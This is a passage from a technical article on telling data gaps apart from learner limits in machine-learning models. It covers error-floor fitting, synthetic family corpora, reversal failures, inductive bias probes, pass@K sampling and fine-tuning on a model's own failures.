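where n is the number of targeted examples, a sets the size of the removable error and b sets how quickly that error shrinks. The floor is the error that would remain however many examples of the same kind the developer added. A floor of zero means that the failure is a data gap. A floor above zero suggests that the developer needs a different kind of data or a change to the learner.

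Suppose two models start with the same error rate and their developers quadruple the targeted data three times. The last column shows a curve with no error floor that fits model B's first two results exactly.

| Examples | Model A | Model B | B's first two results, continued without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 16,000 | 10% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
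| 64,000 | 5% | 13.75% | 9.8% |

Model A's error halves each time the data quadruples, so b is 0.5 and the floor is zero. The part of Model B's error above 10% also halves each time, from 30 points to 15, 7.5 and 3.75, so Model B has the same b and a floor of 10%.

The first two results cannot show this, because the formula has three unknowns and any floor below a model's second result will fit. Model B's drop from 40% to 25% could come from a floor of 10%, or from no floor and a b of about 0.34, while Model A's drop from 40% to 20% could come from no floor, or from a floor of 10% and a b of about 0.79.

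A third result determines the floor in theory. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the error rates and the data grows by the same factor each time,

floor = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) ÷ (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂).

For model B, this gives a floor of (700 − 625) ÷ 7.5 = 10%. But on a test with 1,000 questions, an error rate of 17.5% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A third result of 16.5% would give a floor of 5.4%, and one of 18.5% would give a floor of 13.5%. The fourth result is more useful because the curves with and without a floor are four points apart there.

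Even a well-measured curve can suggest a false floor if the error does not fall smoothly. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* continued the training of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on generated text about families. The test introduced new people in the prompt and asked the model to complete sentences such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". The error was 80% after training on 10,000 families, 65% after 20,000 and 62% after 30,000. Fitting the formula to these three results gives a floor of about 61%, but after training on 50,000 families the error was 1%.

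Models trained from scratch made a similar jump on a harder rule, that a father's father is a grandfather. Their accuracy was near zero with 50,000 families and 47.6% with 100,000. Most of the study's results come from single training runs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but a plateau clearly doesn't prove that the learner has reached its limit.

Other floors come from the test. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will still show an error rate of about 5%. Even when the floor is zero, more data may not be a practical fix. If the exponent b is 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many examples.

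### Holding the data fixed

A developer can also keep the data the same and change the architecture, the training objective or the random seed. If the failure disappears, the data was sufficient for at least one learner. In Levine and Weiss's face experiment, for example, small changes to the network led it to produce new faces instead of copies.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five architectures in this way. They trained each on sequences of moves along a line with five positions, where each move was a step left, a step right or no step. Every network learned to predict only legal moves. They then fine-tuned the networks on small invented tasks that depended only on the current position, and checked whether each network gave the same answer for different routes to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative,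 an LSTM scored 0.78 and a transformer 0.48. Because the networks had the same data and were equally successful at prediction, the difference came from the learners.

Retraining a model with only the random seed changed shows whether the data and design determine the outcome. If the resulting models have different weaknesses, as happened with jailbreaks, the data must allow more than one solution. If every model fails in the same way, the cause could be either missing data or an inductive bias that all the runs share.

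Architectures are hard to compare fairly. Two designs may differ in their number of weights or need different learning rates, and one may need more training steps. A comparison at one dataset size also cannot distinguish a lower error floor from faster learning. If one design has an error of 10% after 16,000 examples and another has 20%, both might still reach zero with more data. The developer would have to measure each design's error across a range of dataset sizes.

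### Training on a known corpus

Nobody outside a commercial laboratory can be sure that a fact or type of problem was missing from a model's pretraining data. Researchers avoid this uncertainty by training a model from scratch on text they generated themselves. They can then add or remove one kind of example and know that nothing else in the corpus contains it.

The family corpus shows how much control this gives. Each person's name combines three parts, drawn from separate lists of 100, which allows a million different names. For the training families, the corpus states every relation in both directions, as in "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 other families, it leaves out the second statement, so a model that supplies it must have inferred it. A third group appears only in test prompts, so a model cannot answer questions about these families from memory, although it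 may be able to answer some by matching the names in the prompt.

In this setup, more data had opposite effects on two abilities. As the number of training families grew from 2,000 to 200,000, models became much better at applying the rules to new people in a prompt, but their accuracy at inferring the missing facts about the 500 families fell from above 95% to below 5%. Adding layers recovered much of the loss, so the likely cause is that a network of fixed size had to memorize far more names. A developer who measured only the second ability might have concluded that the network could not learn the rules.

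The numbers from this approach may not apply to other models or to real text. A 12-layer model trained from scratch on 10,000 families reached 95% accuracy on new people. GPT-2, which also has 12 layers but had already been trained on ordinary text, needed between 30,000 and 50,000 families. Generated sentences are also less varied than real text, and variety affects accuracy. When each of 10,000 families appeared in one paragraph, models completed 13.5% of the sentences about inverse relations correctly, compared with 95% when each appeared in ten differently worded paragraphs. Some of that difference may come from the larger amount of text rather than the varied wording.

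### Trained cases and held-out cases

Comparing a model's results on its training examples with its results on new ones shows where learning fails. If the model fails on the training examples, a lack of such examples cannot be the reason. The small transformer that could not multiply the four-digit numbers it had trained on failed in this way because of the optimization. If the model succeeds on the training examples but fails on new ones, it may have had too few examples, or it may have learned a rule that fits only those examples.

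The choice of held-out cases determines what the comparison can detect. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built a corpus describing 110 categories of animals and objects, with test questions at several levels of difficulty. Invented words replace the real ones so that a model cannot use what it already knows. For instance, "Gruds are a type of abmes" stands for "dogs are a type of mammal". The easiest questions reword a training fact. Others reverse a fact or combine two facts. The hardest concern categories for which the corpus states only the larger category they belong to, so the model has to work out all their other properties from that.

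A random split would mix these levels into one average score. A model could then score well because most held-out questions resembled the training data, but fail every question that required a longer inference.

A question can also seem closer to the training data than it is. If a model was trained on a fact in one direction and failed a question that reversed it, a developer who counted that question as a trained case would wrongly conclude that the model could not memorize the fact. Conversely, a held-out question that closely resembles a training example may test little more than memory. A model may also fail on training examples only because training stopped too early.

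### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

When a failure involves facts or rules, the developer can put the training text in the prompt instead of training on it. If the model then answers correctly, the text contains enough information and the model can make the inference, so the problem lies in what fine-tuning stores in the weights.

Lampinen and colleagues ran this comparison mainly on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They gave it descriptions of the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments and checked which of four names it assigned the highest probability. With the entire training set in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, it was right almost never, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it systematically chose names that had followed a description in other training examples.

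The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning varied with the kind of inference. It was smaller on reversals of invented comparisons, such as which of two made-up creatures is more dangerous. In the corpus of 110 categories, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from other facts about a category. On the categories with only one stated fact, the model did poorly with either method. Those answers all follow logically from the corpus, so the information was present, but the inferences were apparently too hard.

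To repair the fine-tuning, the researchers then gave the model its training text in a prompt and asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. They added the results to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did nearly as well on the celebrities as it had with the full text in its prompt. The added sentences only made explicit what already followed from the original text, but that was enough for fine-tuning to store it.

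If a model fails even with the relevant information in its prompt, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because long prompts can confuse it. Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size for this reason. Success also depends on skills from pretraining, so it shows what the pretrained model can do, not what its architecture could do from scratch. The test is of little use for failures such as extra fingers, because no statement in a prompt would obviously correct them.

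### Information the model holds but does not use

Probes can show, without changing the model, whether a model that answers wrongly contains the right information, as some miscounting models appear to. Even if the information is there, the model may still need more data, not just a way to connect that information to its answer.

A model's failure to use information it contains may still reflect a data gap. In the family corpus experiments, the researchers calculated how likely the right name would be if the model answered from each of its 12 layers. In a model trained on 2,000 families, which almost never completed the sentences correctly, the average probability of the right name rose to about 15% and then fell in the last layers, so the model contained a partial answer that it did not use. Models trained on more data of the same kind, with 10,000 or 20,000 families, did not have this problem.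 In those models, the right name became more likely from about the fifth layer and was nearly certain by the last.

A probe can also find information that plays no part in a model's answers. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the world can be read from the same activations, a probe cannot show which one the model relies on. The result can also depend on how the researcher writes the description. In earlier work on the board game Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled pieces by colour or as the current player's and the opponent's, although both schemes describe the same board.

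### Testing how a model extrapolates

Vafa and colleagues designed an alternative, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model learns instead of what it contains. They repeatedly fine-tune the model on small datasets that follow a proposed theory of the domain, then check whether its guesses about new inputs also follow that theory.

Their main example is the motion of planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

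m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter.

The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass and not on distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, velocities and relative positions recovered the correct law for every sample.

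The transformer had evidently learned shortcuts that were good enough to predict orbits but did not form a single law. The comparison model had the large advantage of not having to work out the masses from the orbits, so its success does not show that the law was easy to learn from positions alone. But the architecture seems to matter. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits after researchers built his laws of motion into its design.

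In Othello, the training objective offers a more specific explanation. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board from the moves played, it often got some pieces wrong, but the board it produced still had exactly the right set of legal next moves. Predicting the next move never requires distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves. Training on more games would not obviously change that, but an objective that required predicting the whole board might.

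The inductive bias probe is also useful in practice, because models that scored better on it learned new Othello tasks better, such as judging which player has more pieces. The probe's main limitation is that researchers need a theory to test against, and nobody has a complete one for flattery or for what makes a request harmful.

### Sampling many answers

A model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to produce the right one. The developer can test this by sampling several answers to the same question, without changing the model, and checking them. If a right answer appears, training only has to make it more likely.

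Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, applied this test to three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice logic questions. "Pass@1" is the share of problems a model solves with one answer, and "Pass@K" is the share for which at least one of K answers is right. They generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then eight by random sampling. Llama 3.1 8B got about a quarter of the test problems wrong in the first answer but right in at least one of the eight samples. Mistral 7B did so on under a tenth of the problems, and Qwen2.5 7B on about 2%.

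Luck can produce such recoveries. Someone guessing among four options has a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of being right at least once in eight tries. A right answer is much stronger evidence on an open-ended mathematics problem, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

Failing to find a right answer is also weak evidence. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time, eight samples will all be wrong in 92% of cases. Even when sampling does find a right answer, it doesn't show why that answer is rare. The model could have seen too few similar problems, or its preference training could have favoured a different answer.

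### What a network can and cannot compute

A mathematical proof can sometimes establish a limit of the learner when experiments cannot. If it shows that no setting of a network's weights produces the right behaviour, no amount of data will fix the failure.

Levine and Weiss proved several limits of this kind for diffusion models. If a network passes everything through a narrow layer with h units, its outputs lie on a surface with at most h dimensions. If h is 1 and the training points fill three round clusters on a flat sheet, the generated points will all lie along a curve, even after training on a billion examples. If a denoiser is a polynomial of degree d, the logarithm of the probability density it generates is a polynomial of degree d + 1. A denoiser of degree 3 therefore cannot represent three separate clusters in a row, because a polynomial of degree 4 can have at most two peaks along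 a line.

Proof that a network could produce the right behaviour is much less informative, because training may never find the right weights. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* explains that the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimizer selects one of them. The image generators in that study have enough capacity to copy their training pictures, and their training objective rewards copying most. But earlier research found that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of pictures. If copying begins after 10,000 steps with 2,000 pictures, it would begin after about 10 million steps with 2 million pictures, and most developers would have stopped training long before then.

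The identity bridge is a similar case for language models, because the simplified network could represent the reverse of a fact all along. A proof about what a network can compute in one pass does not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps or runs a program.

### Training on the failures themselves

Some developers skip the diagnosis and train directly on whatever the model gets wrong. Results from three recent methods show that this can work well, but success or failure may reveal little about why the model made the errors.

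*Differences That Matter* (Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presented AuditDM, the method in which one model searches for another's errors. In 20,000 attempts, the trained searcher found a genuine error 91.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% without training. Fine-tuning on such examples improved the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on all eight general benchmarks tested. Its SEED-Bench score rose from 65.7 to 72.9, above the 12-billion-weight version's 70.6.

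These results don't show how much of the gain came from targeting. In the single-task tests with PaliGemma 2, another Google model, the improved model trained on up to twice as many examples as the comparison model.

The type of example also mattered. New questions about existing pictures raised PaliGemma 2's score on diagrams from 74.7 to 78.2, but adding more newly generated pictures lowered it, probably because the image generator drew diagrams badly. On locating objects, even new questions lowered the score, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the automatic labels were not accurate enough. A developer who had tried only the wrong kind of data would have seen the score fall as they added more, and might have blamed the architecture.

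GapFT, the method in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (September 2026), trains a model on its own correct answers to problems that it first got wrong and then solved within eight samples. The next table compares GapFT with other ways of choosing the training problems for Llama 3.1 8B. All the fine-tuned models trained on the same number of problems, except the one in the last row, which trained on about three times as many. The scores are the percentage of new problems solved with a single answer. The answer-key scores are GapFT's scores minus the reported differences.

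| Training problems | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 55.4 |
| Already solved on the first try | 55.8 | 61.3 |
| Random mix of solved problems | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| First wrong, then solved by sampling (GapFT) | 62.6 | 70.7 |
| First wrong, chosen with the answer key | 53.1 | 63.8 |
| All solved problems | 65.9 | 73.8 |

The gain came from failures on problems the model could sometimes solve. When the researchers used the answer key to select failures, about half were problems the model had not solved in any of its eight samples. Training on this set corrected more of the hardest test problems but caused the model to fail many it had previously solved. On LogiQA 2.0, the loss from these new failures was 11.3 points larger than with GapFT. This disadvantage did not appear when the training set also included many already solved problems, so the harder failures are not useless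 in general.

GapFT benefited most from the failures that were easiest to recover. Failures that the model solved on the first random sample made up about a quarter of the training problems. They accounted for 81% of GapFT's advantage over training on already solved problems when tested on LogiQA 2.0, and 61% on ReClor. Adding failures that took five to eight samples to solve produced no clear gain.

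GapFT beat a random mix in all six combinations of model and test, but its advantage was small, and with three training runs each, only one difference was statistically clear. Qwen2.5 7B barely improved under any method, because sampling recovered so few of its errors. Its remaining errors may still be fixable with information or practice that the model's own answers cannot supply.

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Logics-STEM*, collected questions that a model with 8 billion weights had answered wrongly, retrieved documents on similar subjects, and had a stronger model write new training questions and answers based on them. The table shows the model's scores on mathematics and science tests after different kinds of further training.

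| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.42 | 85.62 | 61.25 | 71.46 | 98.85 | 73.11 |
| 34,000 failure-driven examples | 88.75 | 83.12 | 59.69 | 71.04 | 97.00 | 70.96 |
| The same, plus 30,000 ordinary ones | 91.88 | 85.62 | 62.69 | 73.33 | 97.40 | 73.33 |
| 150,000 failure-driven, 150,000 ordinary | 89.58 | 85.62 | 64.38 | 71.67 | 97.75 | 74.84 |
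| Reinforcement learning on failure-driven questions | 90.42 | 87.08 | 62.50 | 74.79 | 98.40 | 73.93 |

Training on failure-driven examples alone lowered every score. Mixing in ordinary examples turned most of those drops into gains, which fits the GapFT result that a model needs continued training on what it can already do.

Increasing the failure-driven data to 150,000 examples did not help overall. Compared with the smaller mixture, three scores rose, two fell and one stayed the same, and the average went from 80.7 to 80.6. The paper describes gains on BeyondAIME and GPQA Diamond and drops on the other tests, which is true relative to the model trained by reinforcement learning.

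This looks like a floor, but the kind of data changed along with the amount. To find more documents, Xu and colleagues had to accept ones that were less relevant to the original failures, and they suspect that this is why the extra data did not help. The improvements are also weak evidence about new cases, because some of the original failures came from benchmarks on which the paper reports results, including AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

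### Can data and inductive bias be separated at all?

The main objection to all these tests is that data gaps and limits of the learner are not distinct. Whether an inductive bias causes errors depends on the data. For example, a learner that treats every statement as reversible will do well on "Alice is married to Bob" and badly on "Alice admires Bob". The errors therefore come from the combination of learner and data. Levine and Weiss reached the same conclusion about image generators.

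The no-free-lunch theorem, on which Vafa and colleagues base their probe, supports the objection. It states that no learning algorithm is better than another when averaged over all functions that could have generated the data. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of three objects and must guess whether the fourth label is 0 or 1. If every labelling is equally likely, any guess is right half the time. A learner can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others and it favours the likely ones.

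It follows that nobody can divide an error into one share due to the data and another due to the learner. Suppose a developer measures these error rates:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 40% | 10% |
| New architecture | 10% | 5% |

Whether the developer changes the data or the architecture first, the first change removes 30 points and the second removes another 5. The improvement attributed to each change therefore depends on the order, and neither order is more correct.

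A developer can choose a fix without dividing the error between the data and the learner. Each cell in the table can be measured, so the developer can check whether each change removes the failure and what resources it takes. Here, either change brings the error down to 10%, so the better choice is the one that takes fewer resources and does less damage to the model's other abilities. The resources needed can be substantial. Generating the AuditDM examples for Gemma 3 took about five days on eight high-end graphics processors, and GapFT needed nine answers to every candidate problem and a way to check them.

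The objection is also weaker at the extremes. No architecture can supply an arbitrary fact that appears nowhere in the training data, such as which film an invented director made, and more data can't help a network represent three clusters if a proof shows that it cannot. Most failures lie between these cases, where any error floor depends on both the learner and the kind of data. In the reversal curse, a standard language model trained only on forward statements of invented facts has an error floor near 100% when asked for them in reverse, but almost no floor if the training text also states the same facts in reverse.
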